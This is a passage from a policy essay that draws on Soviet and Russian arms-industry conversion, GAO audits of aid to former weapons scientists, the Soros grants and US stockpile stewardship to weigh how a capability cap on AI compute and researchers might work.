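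Local politics also differs, because towns lobbied to keep their bases, while many American voters now want to keep data centers out. On November 3, 2026, voters favored limiting data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026). The measures they approved included five full bans and twelve partial ones. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

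*Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that the measures were spread over 10 states and that voters' concerns included electricity costs and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) also describes anger over pollution. Few of these voters would regret a cap that canceled a project near them. Counties that already depend on data center taxes might react more like base towns.

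Moving chips could be politically harder than switching them off. If a monitored site had to expand to hold more chips under the draft treaty, a new local ban could block the construction, and judging by the 2005 round of base closures, the work could cost much more than planned. Congress could have a commission choose the sites and then vote on the whole list, as it did with bases. But the government already owned the bases, whereas it would have to compensate the data centers' owners and perhaps override local bans.

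It would also have to act much faster. The treaty allows 120 days to consolidate chip clusters, compared with six years to close the bases on a BRAC list. A county could not replace a large part of its tax revenue in four months, so it would probably need federal money for several years while it looked for new users for the sites.

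## The Soviet and Russian attempt at conversion

The United States could afford severance pay, cleanup and aid to towns when it cut defense. The Soviet Union tried to convert a much larger arms industry while its economy was failing, and Russia inherited the attempt when the Soviet state broke up in 1991.

### Production targets without customers

The *Address by Mikhail Gorbachev at the UN General Assembly Session* (1988) promised to cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 people within two years and to draw up a national conversion plan. As an experiment, the government would prepare plans in 1989 for converting two or three defense plants, then publish what it learned about finding specialists new jobs and reusing equipment and buildings. Three weeks later, the Communist Party's leaders were still discussing how to work out practical measures, according to the National Security Archive's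 *Politburo Session* (1988).

The government began conversion without waiting for the experiment. Early in 1988 it had already given the defense sector the factories of a dissolved ministry for the light and food industries. It also told arms plants to make more consumer goods and food-processing machines, and it began cutting weapons orders soon after the speech. *Perestroika and Change in Soviet Weapons Acquisition* (Alexander, 1990), a RAND study, describes this as a typical top-down Soviet campaign that moved large amounts of resources. The campaign lacked the coordination of a real central plan, and the price and trade reforms that might have guided managers in place of a plan had stalled.

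Soviet leaders had been trying for 25 years to improve civilian industry by bringing in managers and methods from arms plants. But Alexander attributes much of the arms plants' success to their privileges. The plants received ample resources and had first claim on scarce supplies, and their customer, the Defense Ministry, could refuse bad products. A plant that switched to refrigerators lost that customer. Consumer goods were so scarce that Soviet shoppers would buy almost anything, so a manager could meet a production target without learning what people wanted.

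Julian Cooper's *The Soviet defence industry* (Chatham House, 1991) reports that the conversion program had run into severe difficulties by 1991. Nobody knew how far economic reform would go, and republics, regions and cities had begun to assert themselves against Moscow.

The rising civilian share of defense-sector output in official figures didn't necessarily mean that conversion was succeeding, because a plant can raise its civilian share just by making fewer weapons. Earle and Komarov's *Measuring Defense Conversion in Russian Industry* cites an estimate that civilian goods rose from 40 percent of the sector's output in 1989 to 80 percent in 1992. A plant that makes 60 units of weapons and 40 of civilian goods would show the same increase if its weapons output fell to 10 and its civilian output stayed the same. By one estimate for 1993, military output fell by 36 percent and civilian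 output by 14 percent, so the civilian share rose even though civilian production shrank.

### The collapse after 1991

The Russian government freed most prices in January 1992 and sharply cut weapons orders. It also paid arms plants late, so high inflation destroyed much of the value of what it owed them. Cooper (2006) collected the figures below in *Developments in the Russian arms industry* and warns that they are often poorly defined. The job figures exclude the nuclear industry.

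| Russian arms industry | 1991–94 | 1995–97 | 2003–04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 4.89 million (1992) | 2.66 million (1996) | 1.80 million (2004) |
| Average pay, compared with all industry | 85% (1991) | 59% (June 1995) | 78% (2004) |
| Military output (1991 = 100) | 100 | 14 (1997) | 41 (2004) |
| Civilian output (1991 = 100) | 100 | 29 (1997) | 66 (2004) |
| Use of production capacity | 64% (1993) | 16% (1997) | 31% (2003) |
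| Share of military output exported | about 20% (1993–94) | 35–40% (1995–96) | 75% (2003) |

In 1985 defense workers had earned 5 percent more than the industrial average.

Earle and Komarov measured conversion more directly. They call any fall in military production demilitarization, and count it as conversion only if the freed workers and machines produce something useful elsewhere. If a plant makes 100 fewer units of weapons and 25 more units of civilian goods, each worth the same, it has converted a quarter of the output it gave up. They could not rely on prices to measure this, because the price of the same good could differ by up to nine times between military and civilian uses. Instead, they used a mid-1994 survey of 439 industrial companies and multiplied each company's number of workers by the military share of its business.

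By this measure, military production at the average defense company fell by about a quarter between 1990 and 1994, and civilian production stayed flat or fell slightly. Companies that had worked mainly for the military did expand their civilian work, but this replaced only a fifth to a third of the military work they lost. The survey did not cover services, so it missed engineers who had gone into trade or business. Earle and Komarov doubt that such jobs made much use of the engineers' skills.

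Military research institutes fared no better. *Military R&D Institutes in the Context of Demilitarization in Russia* (Kosals, 1994) reports a survey of 223 managers at five institutes in early 1993. Only 1 percent called their institute's situation normal, and a quarter said it had effectively broken up. About four fifths had been forced to cut promising research, and most respondents said the cuts had reached civilian projects, including some that might have made money. The sample was not random, but the results suggest that institutes short of cash were giving up the civilian work that conversion required.

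### Why workers stayed

Employment fell by a quarter in Earle and Komarov's survey, while Gaddy reports that arms makers produced barely a ninth as much for the military in 1995 as in 1990. Much of the gap between the two figures probably reflects people who stayed on the payroll with little to do.

Many others did leave. Earle and Komarov cite estimates of 440,000 layoffs between 1989 and 1993, and of 2.5 million people who quit or lost jobs in military production in 1992 and 1993 alone. Most departures therefore seem to have been voluntary. In *The Price of the Past*, Gaddy (1997) connects the industry's decline to market reform, because arms plants lost privileges that had depended on compulsion once Russians could choose their jobs and suppliers could choose their customers.

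The people who stayed often depended on the plant for more than wages, because a large defense enterprise was a company town that supplied housing, health care, schools and recreation. Someone who quit might lose a kindergarten place or access to a clinic, and would have to find housing in a city with jobs. An unpaid worker who stayed could keep these benefits while earning cash elsewhere.

Managers were reluctant to dismantle communities they had spent their careers building. City governments also opposed layoffs, because they would have had to support the unemployed and take over the plants' social services. This resistance is one reason insolvent plants stayed open. It also slowed the growth of new businesses, because the plants kept their buildings and machines even as they lost workers. Gaddy describes many former defense workers who were ready to do something new but lacked the tools.

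Closed cities were an extreme version of the company town. The Soviet government had built them for secret work such as nuclear weapons design, fenced them, and required outsiders to get permission to enter. Their shops had been better stocked than those elsewhere in Russia. After 1991 the fences also deterred investors and customers, and families that wanted to leave could not easily sell their apartments to outsiders. These restrictions kept specialists in place more cheaply than good salaries would have, but they left whole cities dependent on one employer that could no longer pay.

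An AI company cannot hold its researchers this way. Most live in large cities with many employers, and few would work unpaid for long. A government that wanted to keep them in permitted work would have to fund that work from the start.

### American help for the factories

The US Department of Defense paid for some conversion projects under Cooperative Threat Reduction, a program mainly meant to secure and destroy Soviet weapons. Typically, an American company and a former weapons plant set up a joint venture to make a civilian product. The program was controversial almost from the beginning. In *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1994), GAO suggested that Congress consider withholding large-scale funds because conversion in Russia was uncertain. Congress authorized conversion aid in 1992 and prohibited it in 1996, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review.

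GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (1997) audited 24 projects in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. The Pentagon had spent $143 million by March 1997. Four ventures were producing goods and making progress, three were producing but had serious problems, eight had not started production, and five had stopped operating. The other four were housing projects, mostly for demobilized missile troops.

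GAO's job figures for the individual ventures, excluding housing, add up to only about 1,500. About 560 of those jobs were in ventures that had since closed. One of these had employed 88 people to make laser pointers at an optics plant in Belarus that once had 40,000 workers. The venture sold to a world market, but prices fell and Asian competitors were cheaper.

Other ventures misjudged their customers or partners. A Russian electronics company could make 250,000 hearing aids a year and planned to sell them through a government agency. The agency ran short of money and decided to buy hearing aids only for people with severe hearing loss, and the company's product was unsuitable for them. The Pentagon proposed a cola bottling plant for a cruise missile enterprise near Moscow without consulting the managers, who resented such low-skilled work, and the venture never started. In Belarus and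 Ukraine, some local partners had expected to receive the aid in cash.

The best result came from Gidromash, a Kazakh plant that was still making missiles when its conversion project began. It switched to pressure vessels for very cold liquids, employed 374 of its former workers and sold to customers in Europe. Making metal pressure vessels is fairly similar to making missile casings, and the European buyers could pay regardless of the state of the Kazakh economy.

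The Pentagon also gave $51.7 million to the Defense Enterprise Fund, a nonprofit that was supposed to invest in conversion and eventually attract private money. By December 1996 the fund had invested $16.6 million and spent $6.8 million on its own operations. GAO considered the operating costs normal for such funds, but found that this one had no proper benchmarks for judging its success and no final plan for raising private capital.

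GAO could not confirm that the projects had reduced the capacity to make weapons. Most occupied a single building, often an abandoned one, in an enormous complex. A project can benefit its employees without reducing weapons capacity in the rest of the complex, so an auditor of an AI cap would need to count the chips still available for training as well as the new civilian jobs. Grants to individual scientists were a separate effort with different aims.

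### Selling weapons instead

*Russia's Defense Industry* (Kalinina and Kozyulin, 2010) describes a Moscow factory that made S-300 air defense systems and disappeared when a novelty goods store opened. The Russian military had long since canceled its S-300 orders. Many plants rented out space or tried civilian products, but neither brought in enough money. Under President Boris Yeltsin, the government admitted that the defense industry could survive only by exporting arms.

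Exports saved some plants, but sales did not return to their Soviet level. Official figures in Cooper's table show Soviet arms exports of $16 billion in 1990 and Russian exports of about $3 billion in 1995 and $5.8 billion in 2004. The exported share of production rose so much mainly because domestic orders had almost vanished. Gaddy adds that many of the weapons sold in the early years came from existing stocks, so these sales kept few assembly lines busy. He estimated that even $4 billion in annual exports would employ only a fifth as many people as Soviet arms exports had.

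The state tightened its control as the arms trade became more important. According to SIPRI, new rules in 1994 and 1995 strictly limited which companies could deal with foreign militaries, and a state agency, Rosvooruzheniye, took over most of the business. China and India were among the main customers.

Export money kept some production lines and design teams working, which made it easier for Russia to rearm later. Earle and Komarov's finding in 1996 also seemed to suggest that rearming would be easier, because weapons designers who were selling goods from kiosks would gladly have gone back to their old jobs. But idle capacity did not stay ready for long. By 2004 the average worker was 54, up from 39 in 1990, and an official said 70 percent of the industry's basic assets were worn out. Spending on new weapons had increased rapidly by then, but Cooper found no matching increase in the number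 that reached the armed forces.

A cap would similarly tempt chip owners to sell their chips abroad. The draft treaty's ban on selling chips outside the coalition would be hardest to enforce when owners could not find enough customers at home.

### Conversion in a growing economy

Under Deng Xiaoping, China began converting its arms industry about a decade before the Soviet Union did. Its economy grew by nearly 10 percent a year in the 1980s, and millions of families were buying their first durable goods. Arms factories in Chongqing became major producers of motorcycles and small vans. According to official figures, civilian goods rose from less than a tenth of the defense industry's output in the late 1970s to well over half by the early 1990s. Civilian production itself grew in China, whereas the rising civilian share in the Soviet Union was misleading.

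Mao Zedong's government had placed many arms factories in remote mountains to protect them from attack. Even with China's growth, many of these lost money or had to move because they were far from suppliers and customers. China also had advantages besides growth, including a government that stayed in control and reformed prices gradually, so comparing it with Russia cannot show how much each advantage contributed.

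### Bad policy or bad times?

Earle and Komarov found that employment fell by 16 to 19 percent across all the industrial companies they studied, and by 21 to 38 percent at defense companies. So a large part of the defense companies' job losses probably came from the general decline of Russian industry.

Cooper's data also allow a rough test of whether the slump alone caused the failure. If it did, civilian production at arms plants should have kept roughly the same share of Russia's industrial output. Subtracting military output from the arms industry's total gives a civilian share of 5.2 percent in 1991, 5.5 percent in 1993 and 2.4 percent in 2003. The plants' civilian business therefore held up about as well as the rest of industry until 1993, but did much worse afterwards. By 1996, according to Gaddy, imports had taken much of the market for the refrigerators and washing machines that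 defense plants made, even though the plants were closer to their customers. Growth in other industries, such as oil, would also have reduced the share, so this test cannot prove that poor products were to blame.

The Soviet planners' own mistakes are easier to identify because they came before the collapse. They cut orders before plants had anything else to sell, set targets without finding buyers, and mistook the arms industry's privileges for skills that it could apply to any product. A healthier economy would have reduced the harm from these mistakes. Russia did not manage to keep up demand in the whole economy or to help workers find new jobs and plants find new uses. Goldman and Kapstein argue that a government has to do both.

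AI companies already have a civilian product, so a cap need not lead to the worst of these mistakes. But the AI Futures Project's proposal to reserve a minimum share of compute for outside customers is also a production target. It would do little harm while demand for inference is strong, but in a slump companies might meet it by giving inference away or running pointless jobs. The full pause that the group also describes avoids this problem because unwanted chips can sit idle.

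If a government imposed a cap during a slump, companies would already be cutting back on training, but they would have more trouble finding other customers, and the government would have less money to compensate them. Voters might then blame the cap for job losses that the slump had caused. A cap imposed during a boom could end the boom, because so much of the stock market depends on AI. Governments considering a cap would therefore do better to set aside money for compensation while tax revenue is high.

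## Surveys, natural experiments and audits on former weapons scientists

In 1996 Congress ended American aid for converting Russian arms factories, but Western aid to individual scientists continued for at least another decade. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* reports that state funding for Russian science fell by 75 percent between 1991 and 1994. Donors feared that unpaid physicists or microbiologists would sell weapons knowledge to Iran, Iraq, North Korea or a terrorist group.

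How much the scientists received is fairly easy to find out, but what they would have done without the money is much harder to determine. The most rigorous evidence comes from a program for basic researchers, not weapons designers.

### A $500 grant with a publication cutoff

In December 1992 the financier George Soros announced $100 million for former Soviet scientists and created the International Science Foundation to distribute it. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2017) estimates the effect of the foundation's emergency grants, which went to more than 28,000 people. The basic grant was $500 in cash, about a year's salary. Some scientists were earning $7 a month, and others went unpaid for long periods. Low pay meant that foreign money could support more research, and Irina Dezhina and Graham report one official's estimate that it covered about half of Russian basic science in 1995.

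The foundation wanted to pay people within months, so it used a simple rule instead of reviewing proposals. Applicants needed at least three articles published since 1988 in international journals or leading Soviet ones. They also had to have earned no more than $1,000 in 1992, spent no more than three months of that year working abroad, and promised to devote most of 1993 to research. Every applicant who met these conditions got the money.

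That rule created a natural experiment, in which circumstances divide similar people into groups almost at random. Ganguli's *Saving Soviet Science* (2011), an earlier version of the study, illustrates this with two imaginary physicists who each published two articles in 1992. One had published another article in 1988 and qualified, while the other had published it in 1987 and just missed. They are otherwise very similar, so if the first publishes more after 1993, the grant is the likely reason. This is a better comparison than one between all the grantees and all other scientists, which would be misleading because the grantees had published more to begin with.

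Many eligible scientists never applied, and errors in the data put some grantees on the wrong side of the line. About 26 percent of the scientists just above the cutoff received the grant, compared with 11 percent of those just below it. The difference between the two groups therefore has to be scaled up to give the effect of one grant:

effect of a grant = difference in outcome ÷ difference in share receiving the grant

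Scientists just above the cutoff published an average of 1.97 papers between 1994 and 1997, and those just below it published 1.65. Dividing the difference of 0.32 by 0.15 gives about two extra papers per grant. Ganguli's full model, whose results are below, also uses scientists further from the cutoff and adjusts for trends and career age.

| Outcome | Average just below the cutoff | Estimated effect of a grant | Strength of the statistical evidence |
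|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, 1994–97 | 1.7 | +1.9 | Strong |
| Papers, 1998–2002 | 1.9 | +2.9 | Weak |
| Still publishing, 1994–97 | 60% | +8 points | None |
| Still publishing, 1998–2002 | 50% | +41 points | Moderate |
| Moved abroad after 1993, among those still publishing | 10% | −12 points | None |

Near the cutoff, the grants more than doubled the number of papers, at roughly $100 per extra paper. Ganguli counts people as having stayed in science if they published anything during the period. By that measure, the grants had a large effect from 1998, long after recipients would have spent the $500. The money may have kept them in contact with other researchers until conditions improved. But the estimate of 41 points is very uncertain, and the true effect could plausibly be under 10 points or over 70.

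The grants did more to keep people in science outside Moscow than in the city. Moscow had more jobs outside science and more foreign donors, and Ganguli detected no effect there on whether scientists kept publishing. The grants do seem to have reduced emigration among Moscow scientists, by an estimated 32 percentage points. Only about 10 percent of the nationwide comparison group had moved abroad, so an effect that large is hard to believe, though its direction is more credible.

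The foundation also gave about 2,000 leading scientists another $1,000 each to divide among their research teams. Ganguli matched these team leaders with similar scientists who had narrowly missed the award. The leaders published about 8 percent more but were also 5.7 percentage points more likely to emigrate. Support that keeps a laboratory productive may also make its leader more attractive to foreign employers.

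This evidence all concerns scientists who published openly, and a bomb designer had more dangerous knowledge to sell. Ganguli's results are good evidence that small payments can keep scientists working when they have almost no other income, but much weaker evidence about whether the same payment would make a weapons designer turn down a large offer from a foreign government.

AI researchers under a capability cap would be more like the Moscow scientists, because most would have savings and other job offers. Supporting them would also cost far more, since a year's pay at a leading AI company can be a thousand times what the foundation paid.

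### Who left, and what happened to their competitors

According to *International scientific migrations*, the typical emigrant of 1992–93 was a male theorist between 31 and 45 with a PhD and a long list of publications. Physicists and mathematicians made up more than half of the emigrants and biologists about 30 percent. The largest share came from Moscow, St. Petersburg and Novosibirsk. Many settled in the United States, Israel or Europe.

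Theorists could leave more easily because they did not need a laboratory abroad. Times Higher Education, citing Russian counterintelligence, reported that 40 percent of the former Soviet Union's top theoretical physicists were working abroad, compared with 12 percent of experimental physicists. An AI researcher can take knowledge across a border as easily as a theorist can, but needs a large cluster of chips to use much of it, which limits where a researcher evading a cap could go.

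Many scientists also left research but stayed in the country. Ganguli cites government estimates that by 1993 the number of researchers had fallen by 6.5 percent in the Academy of Sciences and by 31 percent in industrial research.

*The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, by the economists Borjas and Doran, examines how the emigrants affected their new competitors. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians moved abroad, and about 30 percent of them settled in the United States, according to the NBER's 2012 summary of the same title.

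Soviet and American mathematicians had worked largely apart for decades and specialized in different subjects. Between 1984 and 1989, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics. Because nobody had chosen a field in expectation of the Soviet collapse, Borjas and Doran could compare Americans in fields where the Soviets were strong with Americans in other fields, before and after 1992.

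American mathematicians were enthusiastic about their Soviet visitors at first, and in 1990 Persi Diaconis of Harvard told the New York Times that having them had been "fantastic". But those whose research overlapped most with Soviet work later published less than their colleagues. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare put the loss at 0.13 papers a year, or 2.2 papers between 1992 and 2008, about a third of an American mathematician's average output. These mathematicians were also less likely to write an outstanding paper, and more likely to move to a lower-ranked institution or to stop publishing.

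The emigrants' own papers roughly made up for the loss, so the total output of American mathematics hardly changed. The emigrants' students did unusually well, but the students of the Americans who competed with the emigrants lost more than the emigrants' students gained. Borjas and Doran's *How High-Skill Immigration Affects Science* reviews this and related work and finds little evidence that the existing scientists became more productive.

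This is probably because universities had a limited number of positions and journals a limited number of pages. A cap could cause similar crowding if thousands of researchers moved into AI safety or another permitted field at once. They would add to the field's output only if funders also provided more jobs and computing power for experiments. Otherwise, many would replace people already working there.

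The result is less reassuring about leakage, because a secret weapons project could learn something from a new arrival that none of its staff knows, whereas a mathematics department that hires a Soviet specialist may only be passing over a good American. The Soviet Union had been fairly closed to Western researchers, so emigrants brought some of its ideas with them. Ganguli (2012), in *Immigration & Ideas*, therefore uses the same migration to study how far immigrants spread scientific knowledge.

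### Asking scientists whether they would go

The aid programs were mainly meant to keep scientists from working for hostile governments, not from emigrating to Boston or Tel Aviv, though that was also a loss for Russia. Deborah Ball, an analyst at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist, wanted to know how many scientists might work for such a government. They reported in PONARS Eurasia's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* that they had seen no evidence that the programs were effective.

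A survey in 2002 and 2003 covered more than 600 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 Russian institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12 percent had applied and been turned down, and 38 percent had never applied. The main question was whether the scientists would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their field.

*Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) reports that about a fifth of the Russian scientists surveyed would consider working in a rogue state. The Wilson Center's account of a talk by Ball gives the figure as 21 percent. Older scientists, women and people living in or near Moscow were less willing. Scientists who had done weapons research were neither more nor less willing than the rest.

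Ball reported that 12 percent of grant holders would consider such a move, compared with 25 percent of other respondents, and concluded that the programs worked. These figures don't quite match the overall figure of 21 percent, since the average would be 18.5 percent if half the sample held grants. The gap between the two groups is still large enough to take seriously.

The survey omitted some of the most important people, the nuclear weapons designers at institutes run by Russia's atomic energy ministry, because the ministry refused access. The survey covered scientists elsewhere whose fields could be relevant to weapons.

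Telling an interviewer that one would consider a move is also much easier than moving, which requires an offer, travel papers, and a willingness to uproot a family and perhaps face prosecution later. The question covered harmless work too, such as teaching chemistry in Damascus. For both reasons, a fifth overstates the share likely to join a weapons program.

Other errors would understate the risk. Some scientists may have hidden their willingness, especially if they suspected that the security services would see their answers. Others might have been happy to advise a foreign program without leaving home, which the question about moving would have missed. A weapons program may also need only a few good people. If 12 percent of 1,000 grant holders were willing to go, that would be 120 people.

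The difference between grant holders and others is also weaker evidence than Ganguli's comparison around the cutoff. Western donors chose people with good proposals, and those who applied may already have had foreign contacts and better prospects. They would probably have been less interested in North Korea even without a grant. Grant holders also had a reason to give the answer their donors wanted. The International Science and Technology Center, which awarded many of the grants, paid for the survey, and Ball's employer helped run another of the aid programs.

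Rejected applicants would make a fairer comparison because they had at least wanted Western support. But the sample included only about 70 of them, and donors may have turned them down for good reasons. If a future program could not afford to pay all its equally qualified applicants, it could get a much clearer answer by choosing among them by lottery and following both groups for several years.

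The survey is more informative about attitudes to permitted work. Sixty-one percent of respondents said Western money had encouraged Russian scientists to do more research with nonmilitary uses, and most approved of limits on weapons researchers' right to work abroad. The draft AI treaty, which cites the science center as a precedent, would also limit researchers' choice of work. The Russian answers suggest that scientists may accept some such restrictions, though respondents may have been thinking of restrictions on other people.

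### How the programs paid people

The main American programs for weapons scientists differed in how they tried to keep people in civilian work.

- The **International Science and Technology Center** in Moscow, funded by the US State Department and other governments, supported civilian research projects. It could pay participants directly and tax-free, so the money did not have to pass through their institutes. A sister center did the same in Ukraine.
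- **Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention**, or IPP, was an Energy Department program that began in 1994. It added to scientists' salaries while they worked with an American national laboratory, usually on a technology that an American company hoped to sell. The company had to match the government's contribution in money, equipment or staff time.
- The **Nuclear Cities Initiative**, which the Energy Department ran from 1998 to 2006, tried to create lasting jobs in Russia's closed nuclear cities and to help Russia shrink its weapons complex.

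GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) gives the most detailed account of IPP. By then the program had spent about $309 million, and its 929 projects, some still in draft, involved about 200 institutes. An American laboratory proposed each project and listed the participants and their weapons experience. After approval, the scientists submitted forms describing their own experience, and their institute's director and a government ministry certified them. One of three nonprofits, among them the science center, then deposited the money in the scientists' personal bank accounts.

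Paying individuals made it harder for an institute's managers to divert the money, but it also required the United States to know who those individuals were. The Russian government refused to provide résumés, and three officials from American laboratories told GAO that Russian law prohibited asking participants about their backgrounds.

### What the auditors found

The Energy Department reported that IPP had supported 16,770 scientists, engineers and technicians. GAO obtained complete payment records for 97 projects and found that 3,472 of the 6,453 people paid, or 54 percent, claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction. Those 3,472 people received about $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid out. The department's own guidance required at least 60 percent of the people on each project to have relevant Soviet-era experience, but 58 of the 97 projects fell short.

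Nearly 1,000 of those paid were born in 1970 or later, so they were probably too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. Officials at 10 of the 22 institutes GAO interviewed said the money helped them hire and keep younger scientists. Many officials worried about losing staff to the United States and Western Europe, so American aid was partly helping Russian institutes compete with American employers.

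The department replied that payment data for all its projects showed that most participants had weapons experience and had received most of the money. The two accounts agree about the money, since people who claimed weapons experience received 60 percent of the payments in GAO's sample. But GAO's figure of 54 percent may not apply to the whole program, because GAO did not choose its projects at random and complete records existed for fewer than half of the 207 it examined.

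People who never claimed weapons experience might also have had it. GAO auditors reported that 90 percent of the participants in one project to develop biological detectors had no weapons background. American laboratory officials disputed this, saying the Russians were under orders not to discuss their past. GAO pointed out that the project leader and other scientists had been free to declare their experience when they applied for payment.

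Other cases are harder to explain by secrecy. A laboratory official was confident that a $250,000 project was supporting Soviet biological weapons scientists, but its Russian leader told GAO that neither he nor his institute had ever done such work. The department canceled the project that month. Another project's proposal listed 27 people, but 152 were eventually paid, and GAO found no sign that the department had reviewed the additional people.

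The department defended paying younger scientists by saying that projects sometimes needed them to succeed and to attract older weapons experts. Some laboratory officials added that weapons knowledge passes from one generation to the next. These are reasonable arguments for including a few assistants, but they could justify supporting a weapons institute forever. After an earlier critical audit in 1999, Congress had prohibited the program from supplementing the income of scientists and engineers who had never worked on such weapons or their missiles.

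Some members of Congress thought the program might be doing harm. Bellona (2008) quotes Representative John Dingell's concern that it had "perversely funded a younger generation" of Russian weapons scientists. Arnaudo reports in *GAO Report Chides Energy Department Program* that some of the institutes had also supplied technology and expertise for a nuclear power plant Russia was building at Bushehr in Iran.

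The same lawmakers worried that American money indirectly supported Iran's nuclear program. According to TerraDaily's *Proliferation program effective*, a State Department official acknowledged that a dollar given to Russia could free up a dollar for something else. But Matthew Bunn, a nuclear expert at Harvard, said there was no evidence that IPP had aided proliferation. Any institute with several sources of income can shift money in this way, so the risk was real even though nobody had shown that it happened.

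GAO also doubted the department's claim that IPP had helped create 2,790 long-term private-sector jobs. The number came from surveys of companies and institutes, and nobody checked the answers. One large American company estimated how many jobs it had helped create by dividing its spending at Russian and Ukrainian institutes by the average salary of an engineer in its Moscow office. The total also included 898 part-time jobs, often held by people who could still be working at their old institute.

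A Russian nuclear research institute had reported 350 new jobs, but its officials told GAO that at most 160 people there worked on the resulting business, most of them part-time. The Energy Department replied that it had since confirmed the original number, counting jobs at partner institutes, and that GAO had declined an offer of more documents.

The thorium fuel project at Moscow's Kurchatov Institute and other institutes is a clearer example of the problem with the count. The department credited the project with 510 jobs, but a separate Energy Department contract supported more than 400 of them. When both funding sources ended, no more than 12 people still worked on the technology, and nobody had brought it to market.

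### Programs without a finishing line

By the time of GAO's audit, the emergency that had justified the programs was largely over. Russia's economy had grown by about 6 percent a year since 1998. Officials at 14 of the 22 institutes said they paid salaries regularly and saw little danger of scientists leaving for countries of concern. The Energy Department had reduced its estimate of how many former Soviet weapons experts there were to worry about from 60,000 to 35,000, but it still based its targets on the higher number.

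The State Department had begun to "graduate" institutes from the science center program once they could pay their staff on time and attract other funding. The Energy Department had no such test and was supporting 35 projects at 17 institutes that the State Department had graduated. It had also extended IPP to Iraq and Libya, partly to keep the program relevant. Of the first $934,000 spent on the Libyan projects, 97 percent stayed at American laboratories.

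The department accepted 8 of GAO's 11 recommendations but disagreed that IPP needed to be reassessed. It argued that an internal review had already justified the program, and that the auditors had asked leading questions and left out favorable comments from institute staff. It conceded that it should think more about an exit strategy for Russia and that its measures of success were out of date.

The Nuclear Cities Initiative ended in September 2006 because the two governments let its agreement expire. IPP continued after the 2007 audit, but its expected budget for 2008 was $16 million, down from $28 million the year before. Russia later withdrew from the science center, which moved its headquarters to Kazakhstan. The programs depended on Russian consent, and Russian officials had less reason to give it once they could pay their own scientists.

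### What the money bought

Short-term pay probably did the most good in the 1990s. Many of the institute officials who saw little need for IPP in 2007 said it had been particularly helpful during the financial crisis late in the decade. The payments were also cheap, averaging about $3,900 per person in the projects GAO examined. The projects gave American laboratories regular contact with institutes they would otherwise have known little about.

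Even this help often arrived late. A payment could pass through as many as seven offices and organizations, and scientists at 9 of the 22 institutes reported waiting between three months and a year for money they had earned. At the start of fiscal year 2003, the program held about $65 million in unspent funds, more than three times what Congress gave it that year.

The record on lasting jobs is much weaker. Even if every job the department claimed was real, there was only one for every six people it had supported. The scientists became less of a risk mainly because the Russian economy recovered and the state started paying them again, which also means many of them were still at their old institutes. This was a success if the aim was to prevent emigration, but it did not necessarily reduce Russia's ability to make weapons.

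A civilian job lasted only if a customer kept paying after the American grant ended. Most research projects produced a prototype or a report, and somebody still had to finance production and find buyers. Sometimes the American partner went bankrupt or lost interest before that happened. One project to build a collection of chemical compounds sat idle for three or four years after a larger company bought its partner. The Energy Department could have withheld part of its support until payroll or tax records showed that a new business had employed people for a year or two. That would also have given it a reliable count of the jobs.

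A government supporting AI researchers under a cap could avoid some of these problems. AI companies know which employees have worked on large training runs, so officials who secured access to personnel records when the cap began would not have to rely on applicants' own accounts of their work. Setting a test for graduation in advance would be harder. Russian scientists became less of a concern when their institutes could pay them again, but an AI company could pay its researchers well while they kept working on forbidden models.

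## Conversion under arms control: test-ban laboratories and weapons uranium

The American payments to former Soviet scientists came with no limit on what Russia's weapons institutes could do. Two other programs from the same years operated under explicit limits, so they are closer to a capability cap. In one, the United States stopped explosive nuclear tests but kept paying its weapons designers. In the other, Russia diluted uranium from its warheads and sold it as fuel for American power plants.

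### Designers without tests

The United States conducted its last nuclear test in September 1992, according to the National Academies' *Stockpile Stewardship Considerations*. Congress then suspended testing for nine months, and President Clinton extended the suspension several times. In September 1996 he signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions.

In a modern warhead, ordinary explosives crush a hollow plutonium shell, called a pit, until a nuclear chain reaction begins. X-rays from this first explosion ignite a much larger one. Designers had never needed to understand every detail of this process because they could test their designs in Nevada. After testing stopped in 1992, they had to vouch for old weapons whose plutonium and other materials were slowly changing. *Preserving the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Under a Comprehensive Test Ban*, a Congressional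 Budget Office paper (Mosher 1997), compares this to keeping a fleet of cars reliable for decades without ever starting an engine.

The Energy Department's solution was stockpile stewardship, a research program meant to replace test explosions with a much better scientific understanding of warheads. *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016) describes how the program worked. Reis had led the team that planned it.

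- Weapons scientists wrote computer models that simulated an explosion in three dimensions instead of one or two.
- They built machines that reproduced parts of an explosion. One takes X-ray pictures of a mock pit as it implodes, and a giant laser compresses fusion fuel.
- In Nevada they imploded amounts of plutonium too small to sustain a chain reaction.
- They checked the models against these experiments and against data from past tests.

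The Nevada site also had to stay ready to resume testing within three years.

To run the models, the planners wanted computers 10,000 times as fast within ten years, before the last experts with testing experience retired. The industry expected speeds to double every 18 months, which would have made computers only about a hundred times as fast in that period. The laboratories met the goal by working with manufacturers on machines that divide a calculation among many processors, and by 2016 they had exceeded it by a factor of 200.

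Planners expected stewardship to cost $4 billion to $5 billion a year, about as much as the testing program had. The whole weapons complex had cost about $8 billion a year before the Cold War ended and roughly $4.5 billion by the late 1990s, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2000). But in Mosher's figures, which exclude the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, planned spending was only 13 percent below the average since 1948. Much of the saving therefore seems to have come from ending production, and the staffing figures fit this.

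| Contractor employees on weapons work | 1988 | 2000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weapons laboratories | 11,292 | 12,300 | +9% |
| Four production plants that stayed open | 30,453 | 10,531 | −65% |
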